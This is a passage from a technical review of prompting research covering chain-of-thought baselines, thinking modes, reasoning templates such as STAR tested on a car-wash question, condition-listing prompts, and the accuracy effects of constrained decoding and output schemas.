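The correction failed on HotpotQA because long answers rarely contain reasoning. The questions often ask for names, which can take many tokens, and the judge found a reasoning step in only 20% of answers over 16 tokens. A higher cutoff did not help, because only 2% of answers ran past 64 tokens, and these included just 13% of the answers with reasoning. Chain of thought also adds so little on HotpotQA that small errors can change the ranking. On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction stopped helping when the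 researchers rejected correct answers in the wrong format.

The formula is approximate even on mathematics. On MATH-500, long requested answers closed only 47% of the gap between forced accuracy and chain-of-thought accuracy in the median model.

The forced baseline is also flawed, because starting a model's reply can change how it answers. When asked for the answer, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely wrote a long reply and scored 36.2% on MATH-500, but it scored 50.7% when the researchers began the answer for it. Starting the reply seems to lower other models' accuracy. When Lei and colleagues began the answers of four models on open-ended mathematics, the accuracy of the first boxed answer averaged 32.8%, compared with 83.8% when the models replied freely with thinking off. Much of that drop must come from the missing reasoning, but some may come from the unusual start.

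### What a small gain means

A small gain over a requested baseline can mean that reasoning doesn't help, or that the model was already reasoning. The forced baseline helps distinguish the two. On HotpotQA, the panel's median gain was 1.6 points over requested answers and 0.7 over forced ones, so written reasoning added little against either baseline. On MATH-500, Qwen4-Max gained little over its requested answers but a lot over its forced ones, so reasoning did help, and the model was already doing it without being instructed to.

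The right baseline depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to add "think step by step" to a prompt can compare it with the prompt they would otherwise send. Adding the sentence gains Qwen4-Max about 3 points on these problems. If the aim is to save money by cutting out written reasoning, the relevant baseline is a prompt that forces the model to answer without it, and the expected loss is about 16 points.

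The wording of the direct prompt can also change the result, so a paper that reports a gain without giving that wording leaves out relevant information. With no instruction about working, the panel answered essentially every GSM8K question at length, and the two baselines disagreed on 49.8% of the pairs. When the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long, and the baselines disagreed on 16.3% of the pairs.

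A 2025 Wharton School report by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues examined the decreasing value of chain-of-thought prompting. As Ariel and colleagues summarise it, the report found that an instruction to reason step by step helps models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but makes a negligible difference to dedicated reasoning models. The Wharton team asked each question 25 times and compared the instruction with baselines that either asked for only the answer or gave no instruction. The finding is useful for deciding whether to add the instruction, but it does not show that the newer models would do as well without reasoning.

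Ariel and colleagues did not rerun the Wharton experiment, so their objection is about how to interpret it. But they retested the older claim that larger models gain more from chain of thought, using eight model series with several sizes in each. On MATH-500, the claim held in seven series against the requested baseline but only four against the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series against the requested baseline and all eight against the forced one. The choice of baseline therefore affects support for this claim, but not in a consistent direction.

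Other prompting techniques have the same problem. Showing models five solved examples, with answers but no working, lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points when the prompt requested an answer and raised it by 2.9 points when the researchers forced an answer. The examples cut the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. They seem to have taught the models to answer briefly, which hurt accuracy only when the models had room to reason.

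Ariel and colleagues imagined a team whose budget covers chain of thought in only one in three of its models, so it must pick the ones that benefit most. If the team chose by forced gains on MATH-500 but used ordinary requests in practice, it lost 13.2 points per chosen model compared with the best possible choice. Multiplying each forced gain by 1 − w cut the loss to 0.8 points. On mathematics, 50 questions were enough to estimate w well, and the estimate can be made without an answer key, by counting long answers.

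### Instructions for models trained to reason

Many newer models write out their steps without being asked to. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) gives the example of Mathstral, a mathematics model that produced a complete worked solution from the problem statement alone. The paper suggests that a chain-of-thought prompt may interfere with such a model by imposing a different style of solution.

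Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when users try to steer the reasoning of a model that always reasons. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, they trained a small model, Resonance-8B, to predict the main product of a chemical reaction, first on reasoning written by a larger model, Kimi K3, and then in two further stages on its own outputs. After each stage, they added one of three instructions: commit to the first well-supported answer, consider alternatives, or think more before committing. The control was the same model reasoning without an extra instruction.

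The instructions changed the length of the reasoning, but none improved accuracy at any stage. After the first stage, the model wrote an average of 651 tokens when told to think more, 451 when told to commit, and 488 without an instruction. Most of the instructions lowered accuracy by up to about one point, from baselines of 29.0%, 38.8% and 41.3%.

Asking the model to consider alternatives raised the rate of phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens, but its predictions did not improve. The model seems to have imitated reconsideration without doing it usefully. Its training may explain this, since only 11% of Kimi K3's traces contained such a phrase and the trained model had learned to work straight through to an answer. A larger model that had learned to check and revise its work might respond differently, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

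Thinking mode affects results more than an added sentence does, but it doesn't always beat an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. Ariel and colleagues compared thinking mode with such a prompt in eight models that can switch the mode on or off. Qwen3-14B scored 87.8% on MATH-500 with the prompt and 97.5% in thinking mode. On GSM8K, its score rose only from 94.8% to 96.3%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 96.3% on GSM8K with the prompt but 55.3% in thinking mode. In that mode, 42.2% of its replies reached the limit of 30,720 tokens, and the researchers counted these as wrong.

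Thinking can also fail to improve results on easy tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on the individual characters of a text. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 88.6% in thinking mode and 89.9% without it. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on four tasks where it was already near the maximum. The paper suggests that the trace introduces variations in format that do more harm than good on these tasks. But Lei and colleagues found that switching off thinking mode does not ensure a direct answer, so these results are stronger evidence against generating a long trace than against reasoning in general.

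### Visible order after a thinking trace

A thinking trace should make the order of the visible reply matter less. Given a prompt x and a trace t, an answer-first model draws its answer a from p(a | x, t), and a reason-first model draws it from p(a | x, t, r), where r is the visible reasoning. When t already contains the full solution, r adds little, so answering first need not cause the large losses seen in models without a trace.

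Few experiments have directly tested how much a reasoning instruction adds when the model already reasons. In one, Devasier's fact-checking study, Qwen3-8B did slightly better when it gave the verdict first. *Exploring MLLMs Perception of Network Visualization Principles* (2025) also found that a Qwen2.5 model comparing drawings of networks was slightly more accurate when it gave the answer first. The paper attributes the small difference to reasoning before the visible reply. That explanation is doubtful because the standard Qwen2.5 models have no thinking mode.

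The argument from p(a | x, t) also assumes that the trace stays the same when the requested order changes. It may not, because the model reads the instruction before it starts thinking. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. It compares the instruction "State the final answer immediately" with a version that adds "and justify your answer". The experiment shows whether a request about the visible reply can affect the thinking before it. It does not compare reason-first with answer-first, because the visible answer comes first in both versions.

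With thinking off, asking for a justification raised accuracy in about 85% of 117 combinations of model and test. This resembles Chiang and Lee's finding that ChatGPT graded summaries better when it had to explain its score afterwards. The answer was complete after a median of about 11 tokens in both conditions, so the models did not reason before answering. Most gains were a few percentage points or less. The average relative improvement of 15.6% makes them look larger because it counts a rise from 1.4% to 2.9% as a doubling.

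With thinking on, some differences were enormous.

| Model and test, thinking on | Answer immediately | Answer immediately and justify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AMC 8 (school mathematics contest) | 23.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 95.0% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, AMC 12 (harder contest) | 83.0% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, HMMT November (university-run contest) | 54.2% | 42.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HMMT February | 28.6% | 44.5% |

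When told to answer immediately, Qwen3-8B left its thinking block empty on 78% of the AMC 8 questions, apparently because it applied the instruction to its thinking as well as its reply. The empty blocks account for much of the 68-point difference.

In all 27 comparisons, three commercial models set to a low level of thinking scored higher when asked to justify their answers, by 4.3 points on average. Having to justify the answer may have led the models to think more, or the request may have helped in the same way as it did without thinking. The request can also lower scores, as it did for Qwen3.5-27B.

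Developers who want the answer at the top can reduce the risk by specifying where it should appear in the visible reply and avoiding words such as "immediately". Researchers testing visible order in thinking models should also record the length of each trace. If the provider hides the trace, they can at least use the number of reasoning tokens billed to check whether the model had stopped thinking.

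## Prompts that separate facts, assumptions and steps

An instruction such as "think step by step" leaves open which steps the model writes. A reasoning template fixes some of them by requiring a line for the goal, the known facts or the assumptions.

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 shows why such a line might matter. It asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away (50 in the original post). They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that only five of the 53 models in a later test answered correctly across repeated trials.

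### How a template can help or hurt

A template can help by getting a premise onto the page before the answer. If the model first writes "the car has to get to the car wash", it computes every later token with that sentence in its context, and "walk" becomes less likely. If it writes "I have to get to the car wash", walking still looks sensible. Let q be the probability that the model writes a line that brings in the car. Then:

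P(drive) = q × P(drive | line about the car) + (1 − q) × P(drive | some other line)

For the template to work, the model must usually write the right premise, and the premise must then change the answer.

There is good evidence that stating a premise can change a model's answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues gave ten models practical choices that depended on an unstated condition, then added a clause stating it, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry". For comparison, they instead added an irrelevant clause of similar length about the couch's fabric cover. The relevant clause raised accuracy by 16 points more than the irrelevant one for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. For the other models the difference was at most 7 points, but most of them had little room to improve. These results don't show whether a template would help as much, because the model would have to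 find the premise itself.

A template can also do harm. If the model fills in the goal line wrongly, the later steps build on the mistake. If the template asks for a conclusion near the top, it can cause the same losses as other answer-first formats. A long template also uses some of the reply's limited length, and its instructions compete with the rest of the prompt.

### Situation, Task, Action, Result

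Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested STAR, a template that job candidates use to structure interview answers. Its steps are situation, task, action and result, in that order. Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of six system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

| System prompt | Replies that recommended driving |
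|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Role of expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role and user profile | 6 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and profile | 19 of 20 |
| Role, STAR, profile and further background | 20 of 20 |

The profile included a fact the model needed, that the user's car was parked in the driveway, but the model recommended walking in 14 of 20 replies. STAR added no facts and did much better. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

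Jo attributes the success to the task line. In all 17 correct replies with the role and STAR, that line was mainly about the car, and in the three wrong ones it was mainly about the person. In the formula above, q was 85%, and the two conditional probabilities were 100% and 0%. The pattern fits Jo's explanation but does not prove it, because a model already inclined towards driving might word the task around the car. An experimenter could test the explanation by writing the task line for the model, sometimes about the car and sometimes about the person, and comparing the answers.

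The study also did not test a plain instruction to think step by step, so some or all of the 85-point gain may have come from reasoning before recommending anything, rather than from naming the task.

With 17 correct replies out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%. That is far above zero, so the template clearly helped this model with this question. But repeating one question only measures how reliably the model answers it, so we can't tell whether the template works on others. Jo also credits the profile with 10 extra points on top of STAR and the further background with another 5, but these gains are two more correct replies and then one, which could easily be chance.

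When a reply was wrong, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model then corrected itself at least 95% of the time without STAR, but in two of three cases with the role and STAR. Jo suggests that a structured argument for the wrong answer is harder to abandon. That is plausible, but three wrong replies are too few to show it.

### The same template in a long prompt

Jo had first noticed the correct answer in InterviewMate, an interview-coaching program whose prompt included STAR, but the program later began to answer "walk" instead. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) compared the short STAR prompt from the first study, which had about 10 lines, with the program's current prompt, which had more than 60 lines and included the same four STAR steps. Jo used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking mode off and tested the long prompt with two candidate profiles.

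| Prompt | Recommended driving | Mentioned that the car must be there | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short STAR prompt | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Long prompt, first profile | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Long prompt, second profile | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

A further 100 runs with the short prompt were all correct. Jo concludes that Sonnet 4.6 benefits more from STAR than Sonnet 4.5 did. But Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR in this study, so the results do not show how much STAR contributed to the perfect score.

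Jo blames the failures on conclusion-first ordering, meaning that other instructions in the long prompt led the model to answer before it had worked through STAR. A striking example comes from a separate manual test with a different profile and a distance of 50 metres. The reply opened with the wrong answer, "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the four steps, correctly noted that the user has to drive the car there, and ended by advising the user to drive.

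That reply shows that an early answer can contradict the reasoning below it, but not that this is why the long prompt failed. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the right reasoning was missing rather than late. An early "walk" might have steered the later steps away from the car, but other parts of the prompt could have had the same effect.

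None of the three conditions isolates a conclusion-first instruction. The long prompt differed from the short one in many ways at once:

- It told the model to act as a job candidate, not an adviser.
- It asked for 30 to 60 words in most answers, which leaves little room for four steps.
- It added rules about numbers, examples and prepared answers.
- It placed STAR in the middle of these other instructions.

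The printed prompt does not explicitly ask for the conclusion first either. Jo points to the line "Lead with specifics, not generalities", but a model could follow that line by opening with a concrete fact. Jo also cites the instruction "Point first", which does not appear in the full prompt printed in the paper.

The conclusion-first instruction also cannot by itself explain why the two profiles led to different results, because it was among the base instructions they shared. The model gave no correct answers with one profile and six with the other. If the choice of profile had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Jo suggests that the first profile drew the model further into its interview role and that the many instructions competed for the model's attention, but the study measured neither.

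A better test would add one line to the short prompt, such as "state your recommendation first", and change nothing else. Removing "Lead with specifics" from the long prompt would test the same idea. Until someone runs such a test, the firm finding is that a template that worked every time in a short prompt failed in most runs of a long one. Developers therefore need to test the template in the prompt they will actually use.

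### A model that the template did not help

STAR did not help a smaller model. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), Qwen3-8B answered the car-wash question under five system prompts taken from the first study. Jo sampled 20 replies per prompt with thinking mode off and 20 with it on, and counted a reply as wrong if its first recommendation was to walk.

| System prompt | Wrong, thinking off | Wrong, thinking on |
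|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Role | 90% | 90% |
| Role and STAR | 100% | 100% |
| Role and profile | 100% | 85% |
| Role, STAR and profile | 100% | 85% |

Jo suggests that STAR made things worse because the "Action" line commits the model to an early recommendation, but the evidence is weak. Compared with the role alone, STAR added only two wrong replies out of 20 in each mode, and with the profile and thinking mode on, it did no worse than no system prompt. The model was already wrong so often that there was little room to detect harm, though the results do show that the template did not fix the problem.

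In one reply with thinking mode on, the trace covered walking speed, weather and effort. It briefly mentioned that the car might already be parked near the car wash, but never settled where the car was. The visible reply followed the template's format, with "Walk to the car wash" as the action. STAR has no line for stating what must be true for the action to succeed, and this model did not add one.

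The apparent benefit of thinking mode disappeared when Jo raised the token limit from 1,024 to 4,096. Under the lower limit, as few as 45% of replies to one prompt gave the wrong answer, but Jo found that 31 thinking traces had reached the limit before the model could reply.

Jo also looked for signs of the answer inside the network before it appeared in the text. Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations, and asked it whether the model was going to say "walk" or "drive" in each of 22 replies. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 replies that recommended walking and for 5 of the 6 that recommended driving. It answered "walk" for only 4 of 23 unrelated texts, such as recipes and code.

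This suggests that the model leaned towards walking before it wrote a recommendation. It is not good evidence that its answer was already fixed, because the oracle gave the same reading for most of the replies that ended with "drive". The unrelated texts are also a poor comparison, because a question about a 100-metre trip may produce activations associated with walking even if the model's answer is not yet fixed. Jo ruled out the simplest version of this problem, in which the oracle repeats words from the passage it is reading, but did not test similar questions that the model answers with "drive".

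The oracle's accuracy also depended on how the question was worded. As a check, Jo gave it activations that included the written recommendation "walk". The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when Jo asked openly what answer the model was going to give, and in 11 of 16 when Jo asked it to choose between "walk" and "drive". Probes trained for a specific task provide stronger evidence about early commitment and are covered in a later section.

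### Listing the conditions for success

Li, Zhang and colleagues tried to elicit the missing premise more directly, with a prompt that told models to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering. They also pointed out that scoring only questions like the car-wash one is flawed, because a model that always answers "drive" gets these right without accounting for where the car needs to be. The same model is wrong if the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash.

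The researchers therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions. In one version of each pair, a hidden condition ruled out the tempting choice, and in the other a small edit removed the condition. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, makes carrying the object reasonable. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the edit reversed the preferred choice. They measured selectivity:

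S = P(cautious choice | condition applies) − P(cautious choice | condition removed)

The cautious choice, such as driving, respects the condition. A model that always makes this choice scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a model that makes it only when necessary scores 1. The human raters scored 0.87, but this is somewhat inflated because their ratings were also used to decide which questions to keep in the test.

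Before collecting the data, the researchers registered a plan to compare three added instructions on four models. The table shows the change in selectivity, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Think step by step | List necessary conditions | Break the goal into steps or resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −1.9 | −5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.1 | −4.4 | −1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −1.3 | +2.7 | +1.0 |
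| DeepSeek R1 | +0.4 | −1.0 | +4.1 |

Only DeepSeek R1's gain of 4.1 remained statistically significant after correction for 12 comparisons. Listing conditions left GPT-5.4's accuracy almost unchanged when a condition applied, but the model chose the cautious option about 5 points more often when the condition did not apply. A test with only car-wash questions would not have shown this increase.

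A fourth instruction, which told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable and check whether its answer would still work, was much more harmful. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 made the cautious choice 31 points more often in cases where no condition required it. A template can introduce a premise that is false in the case at hand, and the model may act on it.

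This experiment is the strongest evidence here on whether listing premises improves decisions, but the required format weakens it. The answer had to appear on the first line of the reply, so unless the model listed the conditions in a thinking trace, the list probably came after the answer and could not have influenced it. The instructions rarely helped in that format, but this is weaker evidence about whether a list would help if the model completed it before choosing.

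An earlier test by the same team allowed free-form replies, so models could list conditions before answering. It counted a question as correct only if all ten replies were right, so the score partly measures reliability. Asking GPT-5.4 to list conditions raised its score from 71.8% to 82.4% on questions where the condition applied and from 58.9% to 70.9% on questions where it did not. Llama 4 Scout improved from 28.4% to 58.2% on questions where the condition did not apply, but fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on those where it did, which were the ones the prompt was meant to fix. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score barely changed.

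GPT-5.4's gains are a reason not to dismiss the technique. But the paired questions in this test often differed in more than the condition, and human graders agreed less with the AI grader when the condition was absent. The two tests also differ in their questions, reply format and scoring, so it is unclear why their results conflict.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports much greater harm from the same four instructions. On average across ten models, they raised scores by 1 to 4 points when the condition applied and lowered them by 42 to 48 points when it did not. With these instructions, the models mentioned the condition in 84% to 96% of replies, whether or not it applied. This suggests that the prompts usually get a model to state a premise but often fail to make it judge whether the premise is relevant.

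The size of the loss is doubtful because a single AI model, Qwen3-32B, graded all the replies. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the original condition from questions but told another AI grader, GPT-5.4, about it, the grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. A grader with this weakness might mark down replies that mention the condition even when they reach the right decision. On the four models that both papers tested, listing conditions lowered scores by 35 to 54 points with the Qwen grader. When a program read the chosen option instead, the change ranged from a 5-point loss to a 3-point gain. The questions also differed, so grading may not explain the whole gap.

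Li, Krishnan and Padman also asked why a model might ignore a condition that it could have taken into account. A probe of Qwen3-14B's activations identified whether the condition applied with 94.5% accuracy, and a probe of GPT-OSS-20B's did so with 88.0%. They conclude that the models have this information but do not use it. The probes may instead have detected the edited words, since "couch" and "lamp" produce different activations whether or not the model takes the objects' weight into account.

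The researchers then copied activations from a run whose prompt stated the condition into a run whose prompt did not. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right choice relative to the tempting one by nearly 600. It had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B, even though stating the condition in the prompt raised that model's accuracy from 76.5% to 94.1%. Copying activations at one layer and one position evidently does not reproduce the full effect of stating a condition in the prompt.

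### Facts and assumptions

Some templates have the model state assumptions. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024), in *Let's Argue Both Sides*, tested one on nine models and nine tasks. For each possible answer, the model wrote down what would have to be true for that answer to be right. It then ranked these sets of assumptions by feasibility and chose the answer with the top-ranked set. In a second version, the model wrote arguments for and against each answer instead.

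The results depended on the task. Compared with ordinary chain of thought, the assumptions version did worse in eight of nine models on each of two tests: CommonSenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge, and StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated steps. Llama 3 70B's score on StrategyQA fell from 74.7% to 45.4%. The assumptions version did better in all nine models at rating the quality of arguments, a task that closely resembles the method. One of those nine results is suspect because the paper lists identical scores for Llama 3 70B and the much smaller Qwen2 1.5B.

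The two versions differed by only about 4 points on average, and their scores rose and fell together across tasks. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from considering every possible answer rather than from stating assumptions. The method also does not separate assumptions from facts, because it does not require the model to identify which statements are given as facts in the question.

Questions can also contain hidden assumptions. "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" assumes that he won two, but he won only one. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) uses prompts that turn a question into a statement and list its explicit and implicit assumptions, one per sentence. It reports that weak checking of these assumptions lowers performance on general questions. One likely reason is that a model will dispute a question it could have answered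 if it rejects a true assumption.

Fact-and-reflection prompting comes closer to separating what is known from what is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues introduced it in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024). The model lists relevant facts, gives their sources, reflects on them, and then answers. The reflection step lets it express uncertainty before answering.

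The method's main benefit was better calibration. Its final version ranked first or second in every setting, including different ways of obtaining the model's confidence. The researchers measured calibration with the expected calibration error and a variant that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The method was more accurate than five of eight alternatives but slightly less accurate than chain of thought and knowledge-based prompting, which also has the model write down relevant knowledge first.

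Zhao and colleagues suggest that this small loss may be a "calibration tax". But better calibration does not have to reduce accuracy, because a model can lower its stated confidence without changing any answers. The extra steps may instead have introduced some errors. The comparison with other prompts also changes several things at once, so it is unclear which step improved the calibration. Asking the model to reflect may have made it more cautious even without a separate list of facts.

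None of these experiments isolates the effect of separating facts from assumptions. STAR adds a goal, the list of conditions adds premises, and fact-and-reflection prompting adds sources and doubts. A direct test would compare two prompts that ask for the same content in different layouts. In the museum example, both would ask the model to state the ticket price and whether it assumes the discount covers all six tickets. One would ask for these statements under the headings "Facts" and "Assumptions", and the other in an ordinary paragraph before the answer. If the answers were equally accurate, the headings would not have helped the model reason, though they might still help a reader find and correct an assumption.

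## Output schemas and constrained decoding

Constrained decoding forces a model's output to follow a schema, whereas a model can deviate from a reasoning template. Researchers disagree about whether this enforcement reduces accuracy, and about whether any loss comes from blocking tokens or from requesting the format at all.

### How masking changes the output

Constrained decoding works on the model's probabilities just before the selection rule picks a token. Software compares the text so far with the schema, sets the probability of every token that doesn't fit to zero, and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1. This step is called masking. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give the rule as a proportion. In full, it is:

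p_masked(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × allowed(xₜ) / Zₜ

Here allowed(xₜ) is 1 for a token that fits the schema and 0 for any other, and Zₜ is the total probability the model gave to the tokens that fit.

The mask allows any token that could begin a valid ending, however unlikely the model was to write that ending. Suppose the schema for the museum question has one field, "final_answer", which must hold a whole number. The model starts the field with "60" 90% of the time, because it tends to write out the calculation, and with "48" 10% of the time. After "60", it continues with "− 12 = 48" 99% of the time and closes the bracket 1% of the time.

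| Reply | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| {"final_answer": 60 − 12 = 48}, invalid | 89.1% | 0% |
| {"final_answer": 60}, valid but wrong | 0.9% | 90% |
| {"final_answer": 48}, valid and correct | 10% | 10% |

The mask allows "60" because it is a legal start, but then blocks the minus sign, so the probability of the closing bracket rises from 0.01 to 1. The invalid replies become valid but wrong, and the valid correct answer stays at 10%.

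A developer could instead generate replies without a mask and discard the invalid ones. About 92% of the valid replies, 10 / (10 + 0.9), would be correct, but it would take about nine attempts on average to get a valid reply. Several research groups have developed ways to approximate the distribution of valid replies this produces with fewer retries.

Whether the mask lowers accuracy depends on how one scores the invalid reply. A program that expects a number can't use "60 − 12 = 48", so by that standard accuracy is 10% with or without the mask. A person would accept the reply, and by that standard the mask lowers accuracy from 99.1% to 10%. Several of the conflicting results below depend on this scoring choice.

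### The dispute over JSON mode

The debate grew quickly after *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with three ways of getting a structured reply: JSON mode, a provider setting that makes the output valid JSON; a prompt that asked for a format; and a two-step process in which the model answered in free text and then converted its answer. Across five models of the time, requiring a format usually made reasoning worse, most of all in JSON mode, while the two-step process did about as well as free text.

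Field order explains one of the most striking losses. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse in JSON mode than when the prompt only asked for JSON. All of its JSON-mode replies put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before it reasoned.

Naming the JSON fields in the prompt also lowered scores. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in free text, 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON of any kind, and 49.3% when the prompt named the fields. Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5%, 87.0% and 23.4% in the same three conditions. But 60% of Claude's JSON replies on this test had parsing errors, which may account for much of its drop.

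Classification tasks often benefited from JSON mode. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, became much better at choosing the right diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helped by narrowing the possible answers. They also tested GPT-4o-mini with OpenAI's newer feature, which enforces a complete schema. The model scored 91.7% on GSM8K with the schema and 94.6% in free text. On the last-letter task, it scored 86.1% with the schema and 83.1% in free text. These differences are no larger than the variation between prompts.

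The company .txt, which makes the constrained-decoding library Outlines, re-ran the reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B and disputed the finding. According to the summary in *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), the company considers the original comparison unfair because the constrained and unconstrained conditions were not equivalent. The company has an interest in the outcome, but the GPT-3.5 Turbo result shows that its objection has some merit.

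### Separating the prompt from the decoder

In April 2026, Lee and colleagues separated the two possible causes of the losses, the format request and the masking, by giving models the same format-requesting prompt with and without masking and comparing both results with free text. They tested ten models and four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX) on MATH-500, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic. The required layouts put the reasoning before the answer, so the losses can't come from answering before reasoning.

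For the six open-weight models, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters, the prompt alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. The researchers found a significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, test and format, and 36 of these effects were already present without masking. Masking raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Accuracy in free text was 61.5%.

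Some losses from constrained decoding were much larger than these averages. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 9.1 points below its free-text result when prompted for JSON and 15.6 points below when a mask enforced the format. GPT-5.4-nano lost 2.7 points when prompted for XML and 59.4 when a mask enforced it. Under the mask, it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". With the same XML prompt and mask, the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7%, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4-nano. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model to produce structured output mainly in JSON.

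Newer closed models lost little when the format was specified only in the prompt. Averaged over tests and formats, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.2 points higher than in free text, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano each scored 2.5 points higher, but GPT-5-nano scored 5.2 points lower. The largest gains came on ZebraLogic, where a required reasoning field seems to have helped models work through the clues in order. Three models without a loss are too few to show that closed models in general avoid one.

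The prompt may reduce accuracy by shortening the reasoning. Structured replies were shorter than free-text ones 71% of the time, and the median reply was 162 tokens shorter. Models were most likely to miss questions they answered correctly in free text when the format made the reply much shorter or much longer. But the researchers sampled only one reply per question in each condition, and some answers would have changed between two free-text runs anyway.

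Qwen3-32B's writing also got worse when it had to use LaTeX, with an AI judge rating the texts 6.8 points lower. Removing the markup before judging did not restore the score, so the markup's effect on the judge probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

### What a second pass or thinking mode recovers

If the trouble comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, separating them should help. Lee and colleagues tested a two-pass method in which the model first answers in free text, without any mention of a format, and a second call puts the answer into the required format. Thinking mode separates the two steps within one call, since the model writes its reasoning trace before the formatted answer.

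The table shows the difference in MATH-500 accuracy between replies in a required format and replies in free text, averaged over the four formats. The last column makes the same comparison for replies given after thinking.

| Model | One pass | Two passes | One pass, after thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −7 | +2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −8 | −1 | +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −7 | +1 | 0 |
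| SmolLM3-3B | −10 | 0 | −3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −6 | +1 | 0 |

Across the three reasoning tests, the two-pass method significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and lowered it in 2. It sometimes even beat free text, as when Qwen3-8B gained 7 points on GPQA Diamond. The second prompt repeated the question, so the model may have corrected or completed its first answer.

Thinking mode raised accuracy significantly in 43 combinations and lowered it in 11. Some of this gain is unrelated to the format, since thinking also raised Qwen3-32B's free-text score on MATH-500 from 84.4% to 93.7%. On the writing test, two passes cut that model's LaTeX loss from 6.8 points to 0.5, but with thinking mode and one pass the loss was 8.4. Using two passes takes longer and roughly doubles the number of tokens.

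### When masking cannot lower accuracy

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a proof that masking the answer can't make a correct answer less likely, as long as the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning trace stay the same. Let x be the prompt, R the fixed trace and Y* the correct answer, which is T tokens long. The probability of Y* under the mask is:

P_masked(Y* | x, R) = P(Y* | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

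Each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step on the way to the correct answer. No Z can exceed 1, so dividing by them can't lower the answer's probability. In the museum example, every Z on the way to "48" is 1, and the correct answer stays at 10%. If the model had put a fifth of its probability on disallowed openings, such as the word "The", the first Z would be 0.8 and the 10% would rise to 12.5%.

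The proof assumes that the constraint permits the correct answer and that an answer the program can't extract counts as wrong. Masking improves accuracy only if it also removes a token that had a positive probability at some step on the way to the correct answer. If the model already follows the format perfectly, masking changes nothing.

The same division works for a complete reply, reasoning included, if the mask rules out only replies that would have been marked wrong anyway. Lee and colleagues' scoring did not meet this condition because it gave credit for correct answers in badly formatted replies, so masking could lower accuracy in their tests without contradicting the proof. Their XML rules also banned the signs < and > inside the reasoning, where a solution might need them for an inequality. The proof doesn't cover the loss from the prompt, since asking for JSON changes the model's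 probabilities before masking begins.

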